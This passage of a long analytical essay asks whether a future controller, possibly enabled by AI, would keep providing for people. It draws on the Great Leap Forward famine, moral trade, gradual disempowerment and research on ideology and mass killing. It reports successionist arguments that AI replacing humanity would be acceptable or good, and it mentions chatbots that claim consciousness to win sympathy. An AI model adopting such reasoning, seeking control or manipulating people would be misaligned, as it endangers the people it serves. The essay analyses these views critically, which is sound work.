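| 1957 | 25 | 195 | 48 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
| 1958 | 34 | 200 | 59 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| 1959 | 44 | 170 | 67 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| 1960 | 40 | 144 | 51 | 2.7 | 25.4 |
| 1961 | 19 | 148 | 40 | 1.4 | 14.2 |

The official death rates are probably too low. Estimates of the famine's total toll run from 16.5 to 45 million.

In 1959 the state took about 40% of the harvest. After selling some of this back to villages, it kept about 14 million tonnes more than in 1957, enough to give 75 million people half a kilogram a day for a year. The exports alone would have fed 23 million.

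False reports explain much of this. Local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests, and the government at first put the 1958 crop at 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the real figure. Planners who believed this figure thought they could take far more grain and still leave plenty. *The Great Leap Forward: Anatomy of a Central Planning Disaster* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributes about a third of the later fall in grain output to diverting labour and other resources from farming, and another 28% to the state's taking too much grain, which left farmers too hungry to work well.

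Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that villages as a whole had enough food in 1959 to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared evenly. Yet more people died in regions that grew more food per head. They argue that this happened because the state set quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when harvests fell short.

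For example, suppose planners want to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain. They expect one region to grow 300 kilograms a head and another to grow 220, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests come in 20% below expectations, the first region grows 240 and keeps 140, while the second grows 176 and keeps 156. People on the better farmland are left with less food. Officials can cause this without intending it, by insisting on the original quotas.

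By the summer of 1959, Mao had heard that the Leap was going wrong. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it at a party meeting in July. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, which made honest reporting even more dangerous just before the autumn harvest. So the leaders were partly responsible for their own ignorance, as they were in Cambodia.

The historian Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), quotes Mao as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, who examined the speech, argued that Mao was instead talking about cancelling half of the industrial projects so that the rest could have enough materials.

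The government eventually changed course in 1961, when it more than halved the share of income it invested and began importing millions of tonnes of grain. This suggests that Mao didn't object to people eating. He seems to have valued steel and his own authority far above the lives of villagers, and to have believed for too long that he could get the steel without causing a famine.

Both cases are imperfect tests, because the governments were poor and any poor government has to choose between consumption and investment. Both also promised that the sacrifice would end in plenty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was investing an even larger share of its output, yet it also spent heavily on foreign grain, mostly for animal feed, so that people could eat more meat. Its leaders' desire to build industry was compatible with feeding everyone once the country could afford both. A controller whose goal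 could never be completed would have no point at which the sacrifice was due to end.

### How a maximizer might still share

People with different values can sometimes both gain by trading. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines that Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this alone, and each thinks the world is better for it.

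The gains from pooling resources could be enormous among people with insatiable aims. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, everybody would most like to fill the universe with simulations of themselves, but also values a common good a thousandth as much. If they pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the common good as they could fund alone, and ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards. Keeping existing people alive and comfortable might be such a common good. Forethought cautions that the result depends on people's preferences, and that people might agree on something worthless or cruel.

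Moorhouse and MacAskill (*Convergence and Compromise*, 2025) consider a mixture of partial moral agreement and trade one of the more plausible routes to a very good future. But they warn that threats could cancel the gains. For example, someone who knows that a utilitarian hates suffering can threaten to cause it. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics tend to regard compromise as betrayal, so they may refuse to trade at all. Trade is also impossible if a single controller owns everything.

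It may be safer to reserve a share for people before anyone has that much power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would provide everyone with $40,000 a year and excellent health care. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the rich give anything matters much more than whether they give 0.1% or 10%. They call a guarantee of at least a small share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Such a guarantee could come from one generous ruler or from spreading influence among many people with different values.

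Bostrom and colleagues limit this proposal to aims that people oppose only because of the resources required. It suits a maximizer, who objects to feeding people only because it uses resources, but would do little to win over a controller who thinks they don't deserve to be fed.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to reserve a share. A utilitarian might be 99% sure that only total happiness matters, and give 1% to the view that rulers owe something special to people already alive. She could act on this doubt by imagining a "moral parliament", in which each view gets seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. The delegates for the 1% view want Earth and care little about distant galaxies, so they can get Earth by voting with the majority on everything else.

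A utilitarian could instead multiply each view's probability by the value at stake under that view. A million digital minds for each human might then outweigh the 1% doubt. People now alive fare better under the parliament, but a controller has to choose to use it, and a controller with no doubts has no reason to.

### Growth that nobody in particular wants

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worries that something similar could happen even if no ruler holds such a doctrine. He co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their future even if AI systems do what their owners want. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he describes a world that drifts toward "growth for growth's sake".

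Like L Rudolf L, he thinks states have treated people well largely because they needed them. Once machines do the work, a government gets little back from spending money on its citizens and may fall behind its rivals if it gives them real influence. People who live on government payments would also have time to campaign for larger ones, giving officials another reason to keep them from power.

Duvenaud also expects attitudes toward humans to change. The resources that keep one person alive might support millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping "legacy" humans alive could then look irresponsible, and asking for special protection for them could look like prejudice against other kinds of minds. Governments and companies might come to see people as "meddlesome parasites".

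Competition alone is a weak reason to stop feeding people once feeding them is cheap. Suppose one of two rival states spends 0.1% of its output on its citizens and therefore grows 0.1% more slowly. By the time its rival has doubled in size 30 times, the state that spends this money is only about 2% smaller. Giving citizens a vote or a say in how the army works might put it at a much greater disadvantage, so competition seems more likely to make states take away people's influence than their food. But people without influence would depend on officials continuing to think the 0.1% was worth spending.

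## Technologists who want AI to succeed humanity

Duvenaud worries that people could lose out to digital minds without anybody wanting it. Some people do want it, or at least wouldn't mind. Writers call their view successionism, but they use the word for several different beliefs: that AI is likely to take over from humanity, that this would be acceptable, that it would be good, or that people should hurry it along. A controller who merely thinks a takeover is likely might spend a fortune trying to prevent it, while one who wants to hurry it along might see money spent on people as a cause of delay.

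### From expecting succession to hastening it

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a superintelligent and hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He would prefer something else but thinks nobody can stop it now, and he worries more that everyone might die.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), cheerfully makes a similar prediction. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or humans augmented with it, will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasoned that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so there is no agreement on how the world should be run. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

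Disagreement does not show that the result is inevitable, since governments that agree on little else have still managed to limit nuclear testing. The argument also gives no reason to welcome the result. Patel accepted all four of its steps but noted that they are compatible with very different futures, some of them terrible.

Sutton has separate reasons for optimism. He considers designed minds the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor, and later added that change should be voluntary.

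Sutton has sometimes been blunter. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2023 talk in which he said AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." In 2015 he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, even if AI killed everyone. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, urged people to meet the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has co-founded an AI company, Oak Lab. When an investor asked whether its success would make humans irrelevant, he said, "I don't think that's true at all", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A founder has reason to reassure investors, but the answer is consistent with his hope for voluntary change.

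Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed AI successors decades earlier. In *Robot* (1999) he called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would approve of AI succeeding humanity only if it were what he calls a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, an entity with greater capability, intelligence, chance of survival and "(subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. "Subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other traits, but a machine could be extremely capable without feeling anything or caring about anyone. In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco for about 100 guests. According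 to the Center for Genetics and Society, his stated aim is an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. But he told WIRED that, if anything, he wanted AI progress to slow down to make sure it was going in the right direction.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, wants to hasten AI's succession of humanity. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Verdon argues from physics that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that people should help this process. Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that the process is good, since a wildfire also turns stored energy into entropy.

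Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", as Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports. Many people who use the label seem mainly to want fewer rules for technology companies. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto, but he also declared there that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism.

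Other technologists want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many of them reject successionism but still expect these posthumans to take over from biological humans. People who can't or won't upload might fare no better under posthumans than under AI. A biologist at a symposium Faggella held in New York told Vox that he expected only a select group of people to make it through the transformation.

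### Shiller's argument

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most careful case that replacing humanity would be good. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, able to fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. Humans have these troubles because evolution favoured survival over happiness.

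Shiller then turns to what people owe to later generations. Most people think it wrong to damage the climate badly for a modest gain, even though those who suffer from the damage would never have been born under a different policy. Shiller argues that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with much less well-being, since the damage doesn't make those particular people worse off than they would have been. He concludes that people should also choose a future with much more well-being when they would have to give up comparatively little.

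The land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives, so Shiller thinks "the good and decent thing" would be for humanity to die out and leave the resources to them. He finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all other animals.

Someone can accept much of this without wanting people to have any less. If a digital mind's happiness matters as much as a human's, people shouldn't mistreat digital minds, and it may be good to create happy ones. Human welfare loses its priority when Shiller asks what else could be done with the resources people use. People then no longer have a claim to food and land simply because they need them. They have to put the land to better use than anyone else could, and they probably can't, because they need farms and houses. A controller with insatiable preferences would reach the same conclusion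 about human consumption.

Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead, but doubts that anyone could redesign humans as easily as build new minds from scratch. He adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by arguing that designers could produce far more varied artificial beings with the same resources. If human diversity had some special value, he thinks keeping "a token number" of people in small communities would be enough.

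He acknowledges that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can treat it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

### Provision for people already alive

Shiller doesn't want anyone to starve, and he rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, and the final humans living in comfort among their artificial descendants.

Suppose every couple had one child, so that each generation was half the size of the last. Starting from eight billion people, all later generations would total about eight billion more, and fewer than eight million people would remain after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. Giving all 16 billion people $10,000 a year for 80 years would cost about $12,800 trillion, or about 1.3 years' income for the controller in the model who has $10,000 trillion a year. Supporting eight billion people permanently would cost $80 trillion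 every year. Even a controller who wants to maximize something might pay the smaller, finite cost for a peaceful transition.

Moravec also expected people to be well looked after. He proposed taxing robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and gradually lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. He thought people could have "a comfortable retirement before we fade away" if they created tame superintelligences to support them "for a while".

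A successionist controller might therefore be generous to everyone now alive while planning for there to be fewer people later. Shiller says nobody should stop people from having children. But without forbidding it, a controller could still offer adults a larger income if they had no children, or refuse to provide for the children. Refusing would amount to a ban if parents had no other way to feed them.

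An accelerationist who thinks the universe needs faster growth might be less willing to wait three centuries, during which comfortable people with the vote could decide to have more children.

### Objections and replies

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If the successors felt nothing, replacing humanity would end everything of value on Earth while looking like a success. Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 70% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100. That leaves considerable doubt, and even if some such systems existed, people might not be able to tell which ones.

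Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness "very reasonable" but says it leaves the moral question untouched. Someone who opposes replacement only because machines might not be conscious would have to support it if scientists showed that they were. A controller who wants to maximize happiness, and thinks artificial minds could get a thousand times as much of it out of the same resources, might favour replacement even if there were only a 1% chance that such minds could feel anything. Such a controller would still have a strong reason to wait for better evidence, because replacement is irreversible and, by Bostrom's reasoning, a delay sacrifices comparatively little.

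A deeper objection is that people keep their claim to what they have even when someone else could make better use of it. A hospital may not take a patient's bed because another patient would enjoy it more. Shiller suspects that people who resist his conclusion are biased toward their own species, much as people can be biased toward their own race or sex. This charge is fair against someone who would torture a conscious machine because it is a machine, but much less convincing against someone who declines to create the machine, or who wants their grandchildren to have somewhere to live. Shiller also rules out force, so he seems to accept that producing more well-being doesn't justify everything.

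His argument may also fail on its own terms, because it applies only when the harm to people now alive is comparatively small. Many people would consider it an enormous loss if their family, their nation and everything they hoped to pass on came to an end, even if their own old age were comfortable. Danaher offers successionists a partial reply in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that people's lives gain meaning from the expectation that human-like lives will continue after they die, and that artificial offspring could help to fulfil that expectation. This might console some people, but it supports having artificial descendants alongside human ones and gives nobody a reason to stop having children.

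Jan Kulveit emphasises consent in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mostly need force or trickery to get their way. He may be overlooking population decline as another route, since birth rates have fallen in much of the world without either. Still, a couple who decide to have one child haven't agreed that AI should replace humanity.

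Sutton and Shiller both say they want a voluntary transition, but neither explains what should happen if most people refuse. Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much say over who controls atomic bombs or governments, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. That objection also applies to anyone who builds a successor that others don't want. He has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If he is right, people who create such systems may owe them freedom, but they don't owe them control of the planet. People could also avoid the obligation by not creating the systems.

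### What the people who control AI companies have said

Larry Page, a Google co-founder, is the most powerful person others have called a successionist. He and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. The evidence is other people's accounts of a conversation around 2015, in which Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for worrying that digital minds might replace humans. Musk has told the story often. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, remembers Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page doesn't seem to have set out this view in public.

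Musk controls the company that makes the chatbot Grok, and his statements have shifted. In August 2014 he hoped that humans weren't just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be one. Arena's *The Silicon Man* prints the two posts together and raises the question of whether he has given up. Fortune (2025) reports that at the launch of Grok 4 that July, he asked whether far superior AI would be bad or good for humanity and guessed that it would be good. He added that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

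According to Fortune (2026), Musk told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that intelligent life beyond Earth is unlikely, which makes preserving humanity more urgent. On 5 October he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) says many people took this to mean that AI should replace our species, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk at least said he would be pleased with such an outcome, which goes further than his earlier predictions. But he didn't say that humans should disappear, and a one-line post is poor evidence of what he would do with other people's food supply.

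Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, guessed in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge* that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He preferred the merger.

Successionism's influence on what AI companies do is undocumented. Vox calls the view "highly influential" and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's New York symposium in September 2025. One researcher from a major AI company said there that he would be "okay with it" if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. But attending doesn't necessarily show agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Vox also mentions that Altman once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds more like a joke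 between rivals than a statement of belief.

The best-known story of this view affecting a company is about opposition to the view. Musk has said his argument with Page was one of the reasons he helped found OpenAI, which was supposed to keep AI safe for humans.

### How common the view is and why it might spread

Large surveys have mostly asked AI researchers what they expect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That estimate doesn't measure whether respondents would dread or welcome such an outcome.

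Impressions from inside the industry are more direct but less reliable. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction argued that it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and roughly another 5% argued that it would be good. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that some prominent AI people don't care whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that they didn't. One man at a conference said he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this belief is common in the labs. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, Faggella told WIRED that people at the big labs know that AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it. That would make supporters hard to count, but he has an interest in believing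 that many people secretly agree with him.

Kulveit thinks successionism will spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. Many others feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Successionism relieves all these tensions, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. Its supporters can also draw on respected ideas, such as opposition to prejudice and love for one's children. AI systems may spread it too, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can win people's sympathy.

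Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who are close to building human-level AI, but he offers no measurements. His theory also can't show that successionists are wrong, since a comforting belief can be true, and many opponents of successionism get to feel heroic too. If Sun is right that the view is uncommon in the labs, most of the people under the greatest pressure haven't adopted it. Kulveit can explain this, because he thinks many of them tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

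## Whether regimes kill and deprive out of belief or calculation

Nobody has seen what a successionist would do with complete power, but there is a long record of rulers with other strong beliefs. Political scientists disagree about how much those beliefs affected what the rulers did. Most of their research is about mass killing, and much less is about withholding food, medicine or schooling.

Their disagreement matters for predicting what a rich and secure controller would do, because wealth and security would remove many strategic reasons for hurting people but might not change the controller's beliefs.

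### Killing as a means to an end

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino gave the best-known strategic account in *Final Solutions* (2004). He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. In his view, a small group of leaders usually starts it, often without the public's active support. They choose killing to achieve something they badly want or to remove a threat. He therefore thinks outsiders can best prevent it by disarming those leaders and removing them from power.

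The encyclopedia article *Mass killing* sets out Valentino's six types. In the three "dispossessive" types, leaders take away a group's land, property or homes. Communist governments did this when they collectivised farming, ethnic nationalists when they drove out minorities, and colonists when they seized territory. In the three "coercive" types, leaders kill some people to make others submit. They may massacre villagers to deprive guerrillas of support, bomb an enemy's cities until its government surrenders, or kill to deter revolt in an empire.

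Valentino also gives beliefs a role, writing that mass killing serves leaders' "most important ideological or political objectives" (quoted in Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing*, 2022). His communist cases begin with what he calls "radical communization". A government that didn't want to abolish private farming would have had no reason to take the peasants' land or to kill those who resisted. Stalin and Mao may have chosen their methods by calculation, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to abolish private farming.

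Wilson Quarterly's review of *Final Solutions* makes the same complaint about the ethnic cases. Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's fantasies, so a theory that starts from his wish to be rid of them leaves out the most important step, which is why he had that wish. The reviewer also doubts that leaders kill only as a last resort, because Hutu extremists let no Tutsi escape from Rwanda in 1994. This example isn't decisive, because Tutsi exiles had formed the rebel army that the extremists were fighting, and the extremists may have feared that refugees would become soldiers too. But someone committed to strategic explanations can find a motive like this in almost any case.

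### Beliefs about who belongs

The political scientist Barbara Harff gives more weight to rulers' beliefs. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), she defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with some overriding purpose that justifies efforts to "restrict, persecute, or eliminate certain categories of people". She thinks such beliefs make rulers more likely to attack groups that pose no obvious threat, such as the Cham in Cambodia. Her list of genocides also includes the killing of about 900 members of Iran's Baha'i religious minority under Khomeini.

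The definition also covers rulers who only want to restrict a group, so it includes many objecting motives that never lead to murder. Harff applies it to strict Marxist-Leninist governments such as East Germany's, to states that enforce Islamic law and suppress other religions, such as Saudi Arabia, and to South Africa under apartheid. She also includes the rigid anticommunists who ruled Taiwan until the 1980s, and Turkey, because its secular nationalists kept religious movements out of politics.

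Scott Straus emphasises the stories that leaders tell about whom a nation belongs to. His book *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015) compares African countries that had genocides with others that went through similar crises without one. According to Kim's summary in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), severe crises escalated to genocide in Rwanda and Sudan, where leaders had built the nation around one group and excluded others, but not in Ivory Coast, Mali or Senegal, where leaders had embraced pluralism.

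Straus's choice of cases is valuable because most theories of genocide predict far more genocides than happen, as Staniland (2016) points out in a review of *Making and Unmaking Nations*. The founding stories also came before the crises, so leaders can't have invented them to excuse the killing. But Straus compares only a few countries, and they differ in other ways. He doesn't think a hostile founding story is enough to cause genocide. In Staniland's description of his view, ideas lay the foundations, and leaders escalate to genocide only when their situation gives them reasons to.

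### Enemies that rulers imagine

Leader Maynard thinks both sides draw the line between belief and calculation in the wrong place. Nearly all leaders who order mass killings believe they are protecting their country, party or regime from enemies, which is an ordinary aim. Their ideology shapes their earlier judgments about who the enemies are and what will stop them.

His example is the Ottoman government's genocide of the Armenians in 1915–17. The First World War made Ottoman leaders fear that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, and because of their beliefs about Armenians, they concluded that the whole people was dangerous. Wartime fear alone doesn't explain the genocide, because almost no Armenians were helping Russia, milder precautions were available, and other European empires with similar worries about minorities didn't try to exterminate them.

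He identifies six ideas that recur in justifications of mass killing: that the victims are a threat, that they are guilty of serious crimes, that they aren't really part of the community, that killing them is a brave duty, that it will bring great benefits later, and that there is no alternative. None of these ideas requires the goal of a perfect society. Britain and the United States were liberal democracies when they bombed German and Japanese cities, and he argues that this bombing also depended on particular beliefs about how wars are won.

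The same ideas can spread among people who have nothing at stake. After the army in Myanmar drove out much of the Rohingya Muslim minority in 2017, a local official in a village that excluded Muslims called them violent. He admitted he had never met a Muslim, and thanked Facebook for "giving me the true information".

Leader Maynard's account explains more cases than its rivals partly because he defines ideology broadly, as any distinctive political worldview. Every government has an ideology by that definition, so his claim that ideology matters in every mass killing is hard to refute. His claim about the six ideas is more informative, since some governments hold them much more strongly than others. But all four cases he studies in detail ended in mass killing, so they can't show how often leaders with the same ideas refrained from it.

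### Harff's statistical test

Harff tried to measure how much an exclusionary ideology adds to the risk of genocide or "politicide", a sustained attempt to destroy a group defined by its politics. She examined 126 episodes of civil war or regime collapse between 1955 and 1997, and compared the 35 in which the government or its opponents went on to commit genocide or politicide with the other 91.

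Exclusionary ideology multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide by about 2.6. For a country in crisis with none of the other five risk factors (earlier upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, rule by an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade), this raised the probability from 2.8% to 6.9%. With all six factors present, the probability was 90%.

These results are suggestive but not strong. If ideology made no difference, chance would produce a link this large about 7% of the time, and that figure rose to 11% in one version of her model. The model as a whole identified 26 of the 35 genocides but also raised 25 false alarms, so about half of the countries it flagged had no genocide.

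Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff had timed her data inconsistently. For countries that had a genocide, she used data from the year before it began, which might be many years into a war. For most of the others, she used data from around the start of the crisis. Hazlett used data from the year before the crisis in every case. Minority rule and earlier genocide then no longer predicted much, but ideology became a stronger predictor, multiplying the odds of genocide by about 3.7. Chance alone would produce such a link only about 2% of the time.

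This is better evidence than Harff's original result, because the rulers already held the ideology before the crisis began. But Hazlett was trying to forecast genocides, and he warns against interpreting his numbers as causal effects. His model, which emphasises what regimes do when they feel threatened, made better forecasts than Harff's.

### Revolutionary leaders

Kim asked whether the kind of leader in charge affects whether a genocide or politicide begins. He counted leaders as revolutionary if they took power by force or mass protest and then transformed their country in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership or the place of religion. Lenin and Stalin qualify, but Khrushchev doesn't, because he was a junior soldier during the revolution. Kim's data cover 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and include 41 new genocides or politicides.

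Revolutionary leaders were in power for 13% of the years in his data but started 18 of the 41 mass killings, or 44%. After he adjusted for war, income, type of government and other differences, their risk of starting one was 1.3% a year, compared with 0.3% for other leaders. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of a mass killing over 20 years of rule would be 23% under a revolutionary leader and 6% under any other leader. Leaders who had seized power without transforming society, mostly through coups, were not clearly more likely to start one than leaders who took office normally.

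Among the revolutionaries, those with an exclusionary ideology had about four times the odds of those without one, and Kim found no clear increase in risk for the others. This agrees well with Hazlett's estimate, but the two studies aren't independent. Both rely on Harff's definition of an exclusionary ideology and on much the same list of killings, so a mistake in the definition or the list would affect both.

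Kim also found that the risk of a killing beginning was highest just after a revolution, fell, and rose again after about six years in office. The risk was still raised among leaders who had ruled for 10 to 25 years, and it didn't depend on whether the country was at war. With only 18 killings spread over so many years, the exact pattern is unreliable, but the raised risk in later years counts against the idea that revolutionaries kill only while their grip on power is weak.

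Why revolutionaries are dangerous is less clear. They tend to be ideologically committed, but they also take unusual risks, have seen violence work, and command loyal organisations that can carry it out. Kim says he can't separate these explanations. Even if a different leader began each of the 18 killings, nearly four-fifths of the 85 revolutionary leaders in his data began none.

The choice of data can also change the answer. Wayman and Tago's *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) found that predictions based on Harff's list could give significantly different results from predictions based on a broader count of killings by governments.

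### Rivals inside the regime

Van der Maat (2020) offers a more thoroughly strategic explanation in *Genocidal Consolidation*. Governments fighting guerrillas usually massacre civilians where the guerrillas are strong. But in about 40% of the cases he studied, including Cambodia and Rwanda, the government killed people in places it already controlled. He attributes such killings to rivalry at the top of the regime, whereas Valentino attributes them largely to leaders' beliefs.

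Van der Maat reasons that a dictator who attacks a powerful colleague directly may provoke a coup, but can weaken him indirectly by ordering violence against an unpopular group. People who profit from the violence become the dictator's supporters. Local officials must join in or refuse, which reveals their loyalties, and the rival's followers get a chance to switch sides. Once the rival has lost his base, the dictator can purge him. Using new data on purges and killings from 1950 to 2004, van der Maat finds that this kind of mass killing and the consolidation of power are closely connected.

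He has two good objections to explanations based on ideology. One is that the same doctrine is compatible with many policies. Pol Pot took rice especially harshly from the northwest, a region run by rivals, though communism didn't require him to single it out. The other is that the timing doesn't fit. A zealot who also wants to survive should secure his position before starting something as dangerous as mass murder, yet these leaders did both at once. A zealot who doesn't care about survival should kill whether or not he has rivals.

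The timing argument assumes that leaders can deal with their rivals first. They can't when the rivalry is about the policy itself, as it was between Mao and Peng Dehuai. Rivalry also doesn't explain why a dictator's supporters are willing to attack one group and not another. Van der Maat accepts that ideology can supply the targets and help to mobilise supporters, so his theory may best explain when and where rulers with certain beliefs act on them. Hibatullah's ban on girls' schooling, which mixed belief with self-assertion, fits this reading.

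### Why motives are hard to infer

Rulers say what will win support, whether or not they believe it. In *Democidal Thinking* (2018), Saucier and Akers describe a set of linked, simplified beliefs that blame an outside group, and they expect most of these beliefs to appear in the rhetoric of anyone who commits mass violence. If they are right, such rhetoric may help people predict a massacre, but sincere and cynical leaders will sound much the same. Private papers, like those the Khmer Rouge left, are better evidence of what leaders believed.

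Harff infers intent mainly from behaviour, such as repression far out of proportion to what the opposition has done, or police who ignore the murder of a group's members. These signs can show that a government means to destroy a group, but not whether it hates the group, fears it, or wants its land.

The motives of people who carry out orders are weak evidence of the motives of those who give them. Leader Maynard reports that only a small minority of killers seem to have acted reluctantly and under threat of death. Most of the rest aren't zealots. Some partly accept the official reasons, others want a promotion or don't want to let down their colleagues, and many repeat slogans they don't believe. Conformists do what those around them expect, and in these regimes an official ideology determined what that was. The lack of zeal among most killers therefore doesn't support sceptics' conclusion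 that ideology matters little.

Researchers also classify ideologies after they know what happened. Van der Maat suspects that they call a communist leader moderate because he killed fewer people, which would create a link between radicalism and killing even if none existed. Harff tried to prevent this by using fixed categories and having a separate team repeat the coding. Her list of exclusionary regimes also includes several that committed no mass killing in the period, such as East Germany's. Hindsight may still have affected how borderline cases were coded.

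The largest difficulty in applying Harff's work to cheap benefits is that killing people is different from withholding benefits from them. Harff counts only sustained efforts to destroy a group. Her list includes the 65,000 people who died when China crushed resistance in Tibet in 1959, but not the tens of millions who starved elsewhere in the country during the Great Leap Forward. A government that keeps girls out of school, or lets a despised minority go without doctors, wouldn't appear on it either.

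Killing is also much riskier for a ruler. Kim notes that soldiers may refuse to shoot, survivors may take revenge, foreign governments may impose sanctions or invade, and the economy loses workers. Withholding a benefit usually carries fewer of these dangers and needs fewer willing helpers, so a belief too weak to make a ruler kill may still make him withhold medicine. The statistics on killing can therefore support the view that exclusionary beliefs affect what rulers do, but they can't show how many rulers would share benefits.

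### If threats and scarcity disappeared

On the strategic account, a controller who has no rivals, fears no rebellion and can produce more than enough for everyone would lack most of the usual reasons for hurting people. The controller would have no guerrillas to starve out and no colleagues to outmanoeuvre. Officials like Dewdney, who used rations to move the Cree off land that Canada wanted, would have nothing to gain from keeping people hungry.

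But even if the strategic account is right, a secure ruler might still kill. Valentino's communist and ethnic cases begin with goals that rulers would still have if they were secure. A completely secure ruler would also have no retaliation to fear. Harff found that countries with little foreign trade were more likely to have genocides, and she suggests that isolated rulers expect to get away with it. A controller whose machines made everything would need no trading partners. Such a ruler might act on even a weak wish to be rid of a group.

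Harff's results also give little reason to think that wealth directly prevents genocide. Infant mortality, which she used as a measure of poverty, made no difference to whether a crisis led to genocide. But poor countries have more civil wars and government collapses, so prosperity may prevent genocides by preventing the crises that lead to them. However, no country in her data was close to the abundance that AI might bring.

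If the ideological account is right, deprivation could continue indefinitely, and Kim's long-serving revolutionaries suggest that holding power for decades doesn't end it. The danger would depend mostly on which beliefs the controller held.

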